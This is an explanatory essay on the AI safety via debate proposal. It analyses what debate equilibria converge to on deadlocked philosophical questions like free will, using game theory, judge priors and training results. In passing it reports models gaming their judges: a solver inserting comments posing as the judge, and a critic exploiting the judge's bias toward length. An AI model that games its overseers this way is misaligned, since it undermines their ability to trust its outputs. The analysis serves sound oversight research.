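# What AI debate converges to on philosophical questions that experts cannot settle

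## Debate as a game, and what makes a philosophical question deadlocked

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for rival answers in front of a judge, either a person or another model, and the one that persuades the judge earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate*, as a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. They compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur cannot evaluate individual moves but can count the score at the end, and so has some idea of who is the better player.

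The hope behind debate is that the true answer will also be the winning one. This is easiest to picture when someone could in principle look up or compute the answer. It is much less clear what happens on questions that philosophers have argued over for centuries, such as whether people have free will or whether there are moral facts. Training still pushes debaters toward whatever wins, so what they learn to say on such a question depends on the rules of the game and on why the question has stayed open.

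### The protocol

Both debaters receive the same question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning whatever one debater gains the other loses, so each tries only to maximise its chance of winning.

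Training works by self-play, the technique that produced superhuman programs for Go and chess. The system debates a copy of itself many times and shifts toward the moves that win. Each side faces a weak opponent at first, and the task gets harder as the opponent improves. People do not have time to judge every round, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and judge most rounds. After training, a user can ask a question and stop at the opening answer, without running the rest of the debate. The answer that debate converges to on a given question is therefore the opening answer a fully trained system would give.

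"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument and leaves out the beaches, the February weather and Hawaii. A debater who switches to a new line concedes the old one and loses. Since strong players pick their best line, the one they follow is evidence about the whole tree of arguments, which is far too large for the judge to read.

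The debate ends when one side resigns because it sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues treat this as the point at which the judge can judge correctly. But a judge whose mind nobody can change may be right or may just be stubborn. In the passport example the difference hardly matters, because anyone can check the answer by calling the passport office.

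### The claim that truth wins

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither debater can gain by changing only its own. Suppose a judge prefers a true answer to a false one 90 percent of the time, and splits evenly between two debaters who give the same answer. If both tell the truth, each wins half the time and would win only 10 percent of the time by lying, so this pair is an equilibrium. Both lying is not an equilibrium, because either debater could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent by telling the truth.

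Irving and colleagues expect real debates to have this shape because of their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They hope that, if this claim holds, both debaters in every equilibrium will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

Debate works well on arithmetic questions. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to some large number and how many of them are in the lower half of that range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits it the same way, and Bob picks again. Starting from a trillion, about forty splits leave a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob has no winning reply.

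This works because there is a fact about how many primes there are, and because the debate ends in a small question that the judge can answer correctly without help. Such a question is called a leaf judgment, after the leaves at the ends of a tree's branches. Without a reliable leaf judgment, the fact doesn't help the honest debater. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip, where debating whether the coin came up heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. The coin did land one way, but the honest debater can't show the judge anything that the liar couldn't match.

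"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment, in which the judge was a small neural network that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it got 59.4 percent of the digits right. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the honest side won 88.9 percent of the time. The researchers could measure this gain only because every image came with a correct label. They also built a website where people could argue over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and found informally that lying was extremely difficult. They conceded that a reader might believe in debate for cats and dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions. They questioned whether argument can move people away from moral sentiments that are wrong to begin with, which assumes that there is a right answer.

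### Deadlocked questions

A deadlocked question is one on which well-informed experts keep disagreeing after long argument, even if one view has a majority. The argument has to be long, since a question first posed last year may be open only because nobody has had time to work on it.

The running example is "Is free will compatible with determinism?" Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including human choices. Compatibilists hold that a person can act freely even so, roughly because acting freely means acting on one's own reasons without compulsion. Incompatibilists reply that a choice is not free if it was fixed before the person was born. The debaters may answer "compatible", "incompatible" or "unresolved". Answering "unresolved" is a stalemate report, a claim that the arguments do not settle the question, and a debater must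 defend it like any other claim. The original proposal gives some support to allowing this answer, since Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and argues successfully that the ignorance is justified.

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, surveyed philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020. According to its *Survey Results* for 2020, 62 percent of the 1,719 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and 26 percent rejected it or leaned against it. The free-will page of *Survey Results* records 1,758 answers: 59 percent for compatibilism, 19 percent for libertarianism and 11 percent for the view that there is no free will. Libertarianism here means the view that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. Libertarians therefore belong under "incompatible",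 and so do most of those who deny free will, although a person can deny it on grounds unrelated to determinism. These categories match the running example only loosely, but a split of about 60 to 30 is a fair reading.

Only 4.6 percent of respondents were agnostic or undecided, 2.5 percent found the question too unclear to answer, and 1 percent thought there was no fact of the matter. "Unresolved" may be the best description of the state of the argument among philosophers as a group, but hardly any individual philosopher would give it as their own answer.

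A 59 percent majority does not settle the question. Using it as ground truth, meaning a known correct answer to check verdicts against, would mark about four in ten experts as wrong simply because they were outvoted. Support for compatibilism in comparable departments rose only from 59.1 to 62.8 percent between the two surveys, and at that rate unanimity would take more than a century.

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, the philosopher Chalmers makes the idea of a settled question more exact by measuring progress as "collective convergence to the truth". Convergence over a period is the increase in agreement on whichever answer is dominant at the end, and his benchmark is the hard sciences over the same period. He argues that philosophy has done poorly on its big questions by this standard. Mathematicians have clearly solved around ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert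 set in 1900 and partly solved seven, while none of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) has led to universal agreement. Chalmers grants that philosophers have learned a great deal about smaller questions and about which versions of a view fail. But he thinks it implausible that the profession collectively knows compatibilism to be true, even if individual compatibilists may know it.

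The words "to the truth" matter a great deal in his measure, since a community can also converge on an error. This caution applies even more to debate. Self-play may well converge on a question where philosophers never have, in the sense that the two debaters settle into stable strategies. That stability would show that neither debater can do better against this judge, which is evidence of truth only where the central claim holds.

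In a paper that LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) announced in July, Lewis Ross observes that philosophers now break big questions into ever smaller ones, much as researchers in a mature science do, yet are notoriously sceptical about deferring to what their colleagues publish. Philosophers have been decomposing questions for some time without reaching agreed answers, which should temper hopes that debate will succeed by the same method.

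### Why questions deadlock

One possible cause of deadlock is that the question has a true answer but nobody has yet been able to establish it. Chalmers leans toward this view of many of the hardest cases. He suspects that an ideal reasoner who knew all the fundamental empirical facts could work out the answers, and that human reasoning so far falls short. He leaves open whether humans can ever close the gap, though he mentions that more intelligent artificial beings might. Peter van Inwagen, whom he discusses, is more pessimistic. This is the hopeful diagnosis for debate, but the debaters would have to both find the answer and reduce it to leaf judgments that a human can get right.

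A question might also be deadlocked because it has no objectively true answer. Chalmers calls objective truth "a sort of magnet for convergence", and without it philosophers have no reason to converge. A milder possibility is that the question is badly defined and the two sides are using a word differently. Chalmers says the free will debate has a significant verbal element. Compatibilists may use "free" to mean able to act on one's reasons, while incompatibilists may use it to mean being the ultimate source of one's choices, in which case both could be right. Chalmers adds that a substantive dispute often remains after such a clarification. In this case, it might be about which kind of freedom a person needs to deserve blame.

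The distinction between these two diagnoses has already come up in discussion of debate. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a sketch of how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. It covered research questions about AI but excluded any that involve value judgments. One commenter on the post separated cases where "there is a ground truth but it's expensive to compute" from cases where there is "literally no ground truth" and people have to deliberate about what they want. The commenter expected the first kind to cause trouble on technical topics too, and sooner than in philosophy, and so thought a general remedy would be worth having. The commenter put ethics, decision theory and some other parts of philosophy in the second kind, and considered that problem separate from making debate work.

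The distinction is useful, but this way of sorting the questions is open to challenge. Most of the philosophers in the 2020 survey are moral realists and would put at least part of ethics among the questions with a ground truth. Whether ethics has a ground truth is also a deadlocked question. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to moral anti-realism, points out that accepting it would still not explain why philosophers fail to converge on whether moral realism is true. A designer who wanted to treat the two kinds of question differently would need to know which kind each question was, and experts dispute this for many of them.

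The remaining cause is that people start from different views and weigh arguments differently. Chalmers observes that nearly every argument for a big philosophical conclusion has a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. A philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can work backwards to find a premise to deny, whereas mathematicians cannot easily reject an axiom, nor physicists a well-replicated observation. Chalmers calls the result sophisticated disagreement, in which better-defended versions of a view replace bad ones.

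In the free-will debate, incompatibilists long relied on the premise that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Harry Frankfurt devised cases in which a person seems responsible despite having had no alternative, and when Chalmers informally asked philosophers for arguments that nearly everyone accepts, Frankfurt's was among those suggested. But incompatibilism survived, and many of its defenders now say that responsibility requires being the true source of one's action, and that determinism rules this out. The forty steps of the prime-counting game lead to a number that the judge can test, but after a long exchange of strong arguments about free will, well-informed people still disagree about whether a person whose character was fixed by earlier events is the source of what they do.

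People who accept the same premises may still disagree on how much each consideration counts. Irving and colleagues saw a similar difficulty in arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, where refuting one piece proves little. They proposed that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack only overstated confidence, but they warned that people often judge probabilistic arguments badly. Another commenter on the UK AISI post feared that human philosophy is path dependent, meaning that people accept an idea, build on it, and are then hard to talk out of it. Such disagreements need not be irrational. In the 2020 survey, 70 percent of those who answered thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19 percent thought they cannot.

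These causes can operate together, and a realist will be inclined to treat the last as a case of the first, because people who start from false premises are making a mistake that is hard to correct. The difference still matters for scoring the three answers. If there is a truth that is too hard to establish, "unresolved" accurately describes the argument so far, but either "compatible" or "incompatible" is also true, so a judge told to reward the most useful true statement has two candidates. If "free will" has no single meaning, neither "compatible" nor "incompatible" is true as it stands, and "unresolved" is accurate but omits the most helpful thing a debater could say, which is that the question needs splitting. If the answer depends on premises that some reasonable people accept and others reject, a judge who already holds one of those premises may think the question is settled.

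## How equilibrium is worked out when the truth cannot decide the winner

A judge who thinks the free-will question is settled will reward debaters for agreeing, whether or not it is. To find out what a fully trained system would answer, we have to define the debate as a game and solve it. Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical model for this in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. They had in mind questions with correct answers, but most of the model also works for questions without them.

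### From a debate to a table of payments

The debate game starts with a world, one complete way things might be, drawn at random from a distribution. Both debaters see the world and the question. They pick answers at the same time, from a set the designer allows, and then take turns arguing until the rules end the debate. The judge may run one experiment, an easy check on a small part of the world. If the question is which restaurant to visit, the experiment might be a comparison of two menus. Each debater then receives a payoff between −1 and 1, and the two payoffs sum to zero. The answer from the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome.

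Kovařík and Carey also define an error, the distance between the outcome and the true answer, but the debaters' rewards depend only on the transcript and the result of the experiment. A true answer therefore gets a higher reward than a false one only if its truth affects the transcript or the result. In the prime-counting game it does, because the judge tests the last number. It is hard to think of a comparable test for whether free will is compatible with determinism.

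One solves such a game by working backwards from the end. Once both debaters have given their answers, they exchange arguments in a zero-sum game where each side sees everything the other does, as in chess. Every such game has a value, which is the payoff the first debater can expect when both play as well as possible. This value is the same even if there are several best ways to play. Strong debaters can therefore work out the value of each pair of answers before anyone argues, so one number per pair can stand in for the whole argument phase.

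The debate can be written as a table of expected payments, with a row for each answer one debater could give and a column for each answer the other could give. If the rules pick the first speaker at random and treat both sides alike, swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the expected payment, and two debaters who give the same answer can each expect zero. This is a symmetric zero-sum matrix game, which always has an equilibrium when the list of answers is finite. The equilibrium can be found from the table without knowing which answer is true.

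Theorists use the truth to judge whether a protocol is good. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for instance, counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads the answering debater to be correct on almost all questions. On a question that experts cannot settle, the equilibrium still exists, but nobody can tell whether it meets that standard.

### How a slight lean becomes a unanimous answer

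In an invented case, two debaters argue as well as they can, one for "compatible" and the other for "incompatible", and the judge sides with "compatible" 52 percent of the time. This lean might come from the judge's philosophical views or from something as trivial as the wording of the question.

In many experiments the researchers assign the sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives each debater one of two opposing statements to defend for three rounds and forbids either to concede. Under rules like these, the debater assigned "compatible" would win 52 percent of the time, and anyone looking at the win rates would see that the judge finds the question close to a toss-up.

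The debaters now choose their own answers, as in the original proposal. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a first debater who argues "compatible" against "incompatible" has an expected score of 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. The table shows the first debater's expected score for each pair of answers.

| First debater's answer | Second answers "compatible" | Second answers "incompatible" |
|---|---|---|
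| "compatible" | 0 | 0.04 |
| "incompatible" | −0.04 | 0 |

In both columns, the first debater is more likely to win by answering "compatible", so it should give that answer whatever the second debater says. The same is true for the second debater. At the only equilibrium, both answer "compatible" and each wins half the time. A user who reads only the opening answer sees "compatible" every time, with no sign that the judge was nearly indifferent.

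The same reasoning showed that honesty is the equilibrium for a judge who prefers true answers 90 percent of the time. It applies to any preference above 50 percent, so the debaters all give the same answer whether the judge favors it 51 or 99 percent of the time. If a judge's preference for "compatible" fell from 52 to 48 percent, every answer would change to "incompatible". Suppose the judge in each debate were a philosopher drawn at random from the 2020 survey who voted for their existing view, and the debaters could not tell who was judging. The system would learn to always answer "compatible", even though roughly three in ten of the philosophers disagree.

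With a third answer, the judge could in principle prefer "compatible" to "incompatible", "incompatible" to "unresolved", and "unresolved" to "compatible". Each answer would then lose to one of the others, so the equilibrium would be to choose among them at random.

### What training reaches

Training still has to reach the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hoped that self-play would find approximate equilibria and remain stable around them. They also described how it might fail if debaters learn to be honest, stop encountering dishonesty, forget how to defend against it, and then lose to the next dishonest strategy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from UK AISI, separately requires that both debaters be honest at the equilibrium and that debaters with realistic limits on computation be able to reach it during training.

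Some equilibria are easier to reach than others. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. An earlier protocol offered only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one debater commits to a strategy and the other replies. That guarantees a winning reply to every dishonest strategy, but the reply may depend on the details of the strategy in complicated ways, so the replying debater has to keep learning new replies. Li and colleagues say that training is much more stable in practice when the target is a dominant strategy, though they do not prove it.

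In the table above, "compatible" is dominant, so training should eventually lead debaters to choose it. But the incentive is weak. Switching to "compatible" raises a debater's chance of winning by two percentage points, and it takes about 2,500 judged debates before a 52 percent win rate is two standard errors above 50 percent. If a developer stopped training early, the model might still give whatever answer it tended to give before debate training.

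The most informative training experiment so far is on mathematics. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models to play both a solver, which proposes a solution, and a critic, which attacks it. A weaker Gemini model voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

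A steady win rate does not show that the players have stopped changing, since both could be changing together. The researchers therefore also matched each player against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and the solver at about 40 percent, with no clear sign that they were cycling through strategies in response to each other. A developer could also run this test on the free-will question, because it requires only the judge's verdicts, but it would not show whether the answer was true.

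Debate training gave fairly good results on mathematics. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with debate, compared with 72.6 percent for a solver trained without a critic, and it held up as training continued. The solver without a critic got worse after its peak because it learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments that posed as the judge's own. But debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge was biased toward length. The researchers think that exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

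I think the evidence fits describing this as an equilibrium at least as well as describing it as a failure to reach one.

If a judge rewards length, long critiques are the best reply, so the critic was moving toward the equilibrium of the game with that judge. Kenton and colleagues could check the damage against correct answers, but they warn that where no such answers exist, a judge may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones.

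They also tried telling the critic to be an honest broker, confirming correct solutions and objecting only to real flaws. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved just like a critic told to attack. Telling debaters to admit that a question is open would probably have as little effect, unless the judge also rewarded them for doing so.

Guan and Hou (2026) had less success in *When Debate Fails*. They trained small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, on a game in which a prover breaks a claim into parts and an estimator gives each part a probability. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy hovered around 60 percent with no clear upward trend, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. Guan and Hou call the failure structural, but they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes,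 and their experiments cannot separate these explanations. The result does show that training may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists in theory.

### When debaters may answer with a number

The debaters all answered "compatible" because they had to choose between two answers. Kovařík and Carey also study a simpler game, feature debate, in which an answer can be any number from 0 to 1. A debater could then answer with the probability that compatibilism is true.

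Feature debate takes its inspiration from the experiment in which debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit. A world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for the output of some function f of those features. Each argument reveals one feature, and each debater makes N arguments. The judge starts with a prior over worlds, updates it by Bayes' rule, and finishes with an expected value for the answer, written f̂. If the debaters answered a₁ and a₂, the first receives

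|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second receives the same amount with the sign reversed. Each debater loses by being far from the judge's final belief and gains when its opponent is far from it. If the belief ends at 0.6 and the answers were 0.7 and 0.2, the first debater receives 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. It receives this even if the true answer is 0, in which case the second debater was much closer to the truth.

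The debater with the higher answer tries to raise f̂, and its opponent tries to lower it. Even when both play optimally, the result can depend on who speaks first, because the last speaker has an advantage. Optimal play therefore produces a lower and an upper extreme belief. Kovařík and Carey's Lemma 8 shows that the optimal answers are exactly the numbers between these two beliefs, inclusive.

Suppose the extremes are 0.4 and 0.7, and one debater answers 0.9 while the opponent answers 0.5. If the debater who answers 0.9 speaks second, the belief ends at 0.7 and that debater's reward is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. If the same debater speaks first, the belief ends at 0.4 and the reward is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The average reward is −0.2, and 0.9 lies 0.2 above the range. Whatever the opponent says, an answer outside the range lowers the debater's average reward in proportion to its distance from the range,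 and all answers inside the range do equally well.

The true answer may lie outside the range, in which case an honest debater loses to anyone who answers inside it. Under optimal play, the error is at most the distance from the truth to the farther end of the range.

If the judge's belief ends at 0.52 regardless of who speaks first, the only optimal answer is 0.52. This is more informative than a unanimous "compatible" because it shows the user that the judge was almost undecided. If the rules allowed only 0 and 1, answering 1 would score 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 against an answer of 0, so both debaters would again give the same confident answer. But 0.52 still describes this judge's belief after this debate, and another judge could produce a different number.

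### Enough rounds to reveal everything

Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if every equilibrium leads to an outcome with no error. Feature debate has this property whenever the answer depends on at most N features, where N is the number of arguments each side may make. Either debater can then reveal all the relevant features alone, so the judge can compute the exact answer whatever the opponent does. Both extreme beliefs therefore equal the truth, and by Lemma 8 the truth is the only optimal answer.

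The guarantee can fail completely if there is just one more relevant feature than the honest debater can show. Suppose a claim is true only if N + 1 conditions all hold, and the judge assigns the claim zero probability until it has seen all of them. Even when the claim is true, the honest debater can show only N conditions, while the opponent spends its turns on irrelevant features. The judge still believes the claim is false, which is the largest possible error. In another construction, the best answer is one half although the truth is 0 or 1.

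Objections increase the number of rounds a debate needs. Kovařík and Carey describe a debater who raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix. The problem defeats the claim until the honest debater uses a turn to reveal the fix, and some problems take several turns to explain away. A dishonest debater can stall this way until the judge runs out of patience.

They also prove a milder result for questions on which each feature matters at most half as much as the one before. Each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. If the answer can vary by at most L in total, the error after N rounds is at most L divided by 2^√N, with the root rounded down. After sixteen rounds, the error is at most a sixteenth of L, so the debate can be nearly right long before it has covered everything.

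One might hope that a deadlocked question could meet either condition given enough rounds. Philosophers have raised a finite number of considerations about free will, and AI debaters could get through them much faster than people have.

A bigger obstacle than the number of rounds is that the judge in a feature debate knows the function f from the start and lacks only the values of the features, each of which it can check. In the free-will dispute, the disagreement is mostly about f. A compatibilist and an incompatibilist can agree on features such as what shaped a person's character, what reasons she acted on and whether anyone forced her, and still disagree about whether she acted freely.

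A defender of debate could reply that the disputed principles are features too, such as whether responsibility requires being the ultimate source of one's action. But the judge would then have to check that principle, with little except intuition to check it against. Li and colleagues represent human judgment as an oracle that answers yes or no to any question, and their protocol ends when a human judges one small sub-claim directly. If one judge answers yes to the principle about ultimate sources and another answers no, each debate could follow its judge's small judgments faultlessly, yet the first would end in "incompatible" and the second in "compatible".

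How serious this is depends on why the question is deadlocked. If Chalmers is right that an ideal reasoner could work out the answer from the empirical facts, then there is a correct f, and a good debate might teach it to the judge through steps the judge can follow. The sufficient-length result does not cover that case, because arguments in a feature debate only reveal feature values and do not improve the judge's understanding of f. If there is no true answer, there is no error to measure, so the condition does not apply, though the payoffs and the equilibrium stay the same.

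### What the model assumes about arguments and judges

Debaters in a feature debate never lie about a feature. Kovařík and Carey justify this assumption on the grounds that an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could test and penalise it. But in a philosophical dispute, a debater can assert a premise it has no reason to believe, and the judge may have no way to test for this. The model therefore leaves out much of what could go wrong on questions that experts cannot settle.

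It also leaves out high-level claims. In one of Kovařík and Carey's examples, a debater says a brown patch in a picture is a dog's ear, and the opponent says it is a collar on a white cat. Each claim commits the debater to further claims, until one debater contradicts themselves or the dispute can be settled by checking a single pixel. Kovařík and Carey think such commitments are critical to the success of debate, because a debater who is describing the real world should find it easier to stay consistent. This advantage is probably smaller in a debate about free will, because centuries of criticism have already removed most of the inconsistent versions of both views.

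In the basic model, the debaters know everything about the world, so in a debate about free will they would already know the answer. Kovařík and Carey mention debaters with partial information as an extension. The assumption of full knowledge matters less than it seems for predicting which answer wins, because a debater that does not know whether compatibilism is true can still learn which answers a judge rewards.

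The judge is idealised as well. It applies Bayes' rule without mistakes, but it treats the arguments as if they had turned up by chance, ignoring that debaters selected them to win. Nobody can bribe or threaten it, though Kovařík and Carey accept that a real debater might try. Its prior also matches the distribution the worlds are drawn from. To model a biased judge, Kovařík and Carey suggest substituting a different prior and computing the payoffs from the resulting belief.

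Lemma 8 still holds for a judge with a biased prior, but the two extremes are now calculated from that prior. If the debaters can reveal every relevant feature, the bias disappears because the judge can then compute the answer exactly. Otherwise, the bias remains in f̂ and affects which answer wins. When the pieces of evidence are independent, the bias is a fixed term in a simple sum.

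## Verdicts fixed by the judge's starting beliefs

Two judges can hear the same debate about free will, follow every argument without a mistake, and still pick different winners because they started with different beliefs. We can work out exactly when this happens in a debate with independent evidence, one of the special cases that Kovařík and Carey study.

### The prior as a term in a sum

In this version of feature debate, the question is about a hidden fact X, which is either true or false. The debaters can reveal features of the world that bear on X, but never X itself. The features are independent given X, so one feature is evidence about another only through X. Kovařík and Carey think this assumption is often a reasonable approximation when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car, and an especially good one for questionnaire results from unconnected respondents.

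The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a probability of 0.7 has 0.85, and a probability of 0.2 has −1.39. In this form, Bayes' rule tells the judge to add a weight for each new argument:

weight = log [ P(feature if X is true) / P(feature if X is false) ]

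A weight of +1 multiplies the odds in favour of X by about 2.7. Because the weights simply add up, each debater should present the strongest arguments for its own side, whatever the opponent does and whoever speaks first. According to Kovařík and Carey's Corollary 12, the debate then has only one equilibrium, in which both debaters answer with the probability whose log-odds are

prior log-odds + the N strongest arguments for − the N strongest arguments against

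with N arguments per side, as before.

Let X be the claim that free will is compatible with determinism. In an invented three-round debate, the arguments for X have weights of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.3, and those against X have weights of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2. The totals are 2.6 and 1.6, so the net evidence for X is +1. The table shows the final beliefs of two judges, who start at 0.7 and 0.2, after this and other amounts of net evidence.

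| Net evidence for "compatible" | Judge who starts at 0.7 | Judge who starts at 0.2 | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.46 | 0.08 | both "incompatible" |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | split |
| +1 | 0.86 | 0.40 | split |
| +2 | 0.95 | 0.65 | both "compatible" |

If the evidence balances, both judges keep their starting beliefs. With net evidence of +1, both move toward "compatible" but still disagree. Debaters who may answer with a number will say 0.86 to the first judge and 0.40 to the second, using the same arguments. Debaters who must choose between the two answers will always say "compatible" to the first judge and "incompatible" to the second.

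A judge's prior determines the verdict unless the net evidence points the other way and outweighs the prior log-odds. To reach a verdict of "compatible", the judge who starts at 0.2 needs net evidence above 1.39, which means arguments that favour "compatible" by more than four to one. A judge who starts at 0.01 needs more than 99 to one. The two judges in the table disagree whenever the net evidence falls between −0.85 and +1.39. The width of this range equals the distance between their priors in log-odds, so judges who start further apart disagree over a wider range of net evidence.

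### Why hearing everything may not help

In an ordinary feature debate, revealing every relevant feature cancels a biased prior. That doesn't happen here, because nobody ever reveals X. Kovařík and Carey define the true answer in this case as the probability of X given all the features, and that probability depends on the prior.

Measured in log-odds, the judge's error therefore depends only on the arguments that each side had no time to present. The error is the gap between the judge's final belief and the true answer, and the prior cancels out because it appears in both. If we measured each of the two judges against their own prior, both could hear every argument, make no error, and still end at 0.86 and 0.40.

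Kovařík and Carey's assumption that the judge starts with the right prior avoids this. Sometimes one can check such an assumption. For example, a doctor's prior that a patient has a disease should roughly match how common the disease is among similar patients. But nobody can count how often compatibilism turns out to be true, so there is no comparable way to choose between starting at 0.7 and starting at 0.2.

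Enough evidence can still outweigh any starting belief short of certainty. Two people who disagree about whether a coin is biased, for example, can keep tossing it. Philosophers can't keep generating new, independent evidence about free will in this way. They have a limited number of arguments, and debaters who start with the strongest will soon have only weak ones left.

Kovařík and Carey use this to show when a debate can stop early. If a debater's latest argument had a weight of 0.3 and one round remains, that debater can add at most 0.3 more. In the invented debate, the judge who started at 0.2 has log-odds of −0.39 after three rounds, so a fourth round could not bring this judge to "compatible" even if the other debater said nothing.

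### Judges who weigh the same argument differently

So far, both judges have given each argument the same weight. But judges can also disagree about how likely the feature would be if X were true and if X were false, and the argument's weight depends on those two likelihoods.

One argument for "incompatible" has the premise that people act freely only if they are the ultimate source of their actions, in a sense that determinism rules out. If the premise is true, "incompatible" follows. Two hypothetical judges have not noticed this connection and treat the premise and compatibilism as unrelated. The first gives the premise a probability of 0.9 and compatibilism 0.5, while the second gives the premise 0.5 and compatibilism 0.9.

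Once the judges see that the argument is valid, they must rule out the premise and compatibilism both being true. The first judge's probability for compatibilism then drops from 0.5 to 0.09. The second judge's drops only from 0.9 to 0.82, while their probability for the premise falls from 0.5 to 0.09. Both judges apply Bayes' rule correctly, but the first takes the argument as a proof of incompatibilism and the second takes it as a refutation of the premise.

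In this setup, a valid argument whose premise has probability p shifts the log-odds against its target by −log(1 − p), which is 2.3 for the first judge and 0.7 for the second. An argument's weight therefore depends partly on the judge's other beliefs.

Two judges can reach opposite verdicts even if they start with the same view of the question. Suppose both begin at 0.5 on compatibilism. Each hears the argument above and one for "compatible", whose premise is that acting on one's own reasons without compulsion is enough for freedom. If the first judge gives the two premises probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.2 and 0.9, the first ends at 0.11 and the second at 0.89. A developer who screened out everyone with an opinion about free will would still have judges whose verdicts depended on what they believed beforehand.

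Further rounds let the debaters argue about the premises, but they leave the judge's prior unchanged. Each new argument only adds a term to the sum, with the weight the judge gives it. For example, the incompatibilist might describe a person whose entire character was designed by someone else, and ask whether that person acts freely. A compatibilist judge may simply answer yes, which is the kind of easy escape that Chalmers described.

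Extra rounds are more useful in mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to its level with the stronger judge and no reply. A mathematical reply can point to a step that even a weak judge can check, whereas a reply in a dispute about free will usually points to another premise.

### Arguments that share a premise

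The assumption that arguments are independent fits philosophy poorly, because arguments for the same conclusion often share a premise. For example, one argument for "incompatible" might be about blame and another about pride in one's achievements, but both might assume that people must be the ultimate source of what they do.

Suppose a judge starts by giving compatibilism a probability of 0.7 and this premise a probability of 0.5. The first argument lowers the probability of compatibilism to 0.54. The second should change nothing, because the judge has already ruled out that the premise and compatibilism are both true. A judge who mistakes the two arguments for independent evidence will lower the probability twice for the same reason and end at 0.37, which reverses the verdict.

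Debaters trained to win would have reason to present one consideration as if it were several. An opponent could point out the overlap and defeat all the arguments by refuting their shared premise. But the judge would have to work out what each argument relies on, and philosophers disagree about how blame, alternatives and the sources of action are connected.

Corollary 12 no longer holds when arguments overlap. The best argument to make can then depend on what has already been said, and the debate may again have a range of optimal answers. But Bayes' rule still applies to the transcript as a whole, so a judge's final log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the weight of the entire exchange. The exchange must therefore outweigh the prior to change the verdict.

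### Experiments with judges who start out wrong

How firmly real judges hold to their starting beliefs is an empirical question, because they do not add up log-odds. On factual questions, debate can move some people away from a wrong answer. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half of their judges started with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to misjudge claims about how the United States regulated them in the 1970s.

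Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments over five experiments. In the ordinary debate experiment, people chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, but the change was not statistically significant.

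The debate group's accuracy started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of its gain may have been a return toward chance. Even after the debate, more than four in ten judges chose the false statement.

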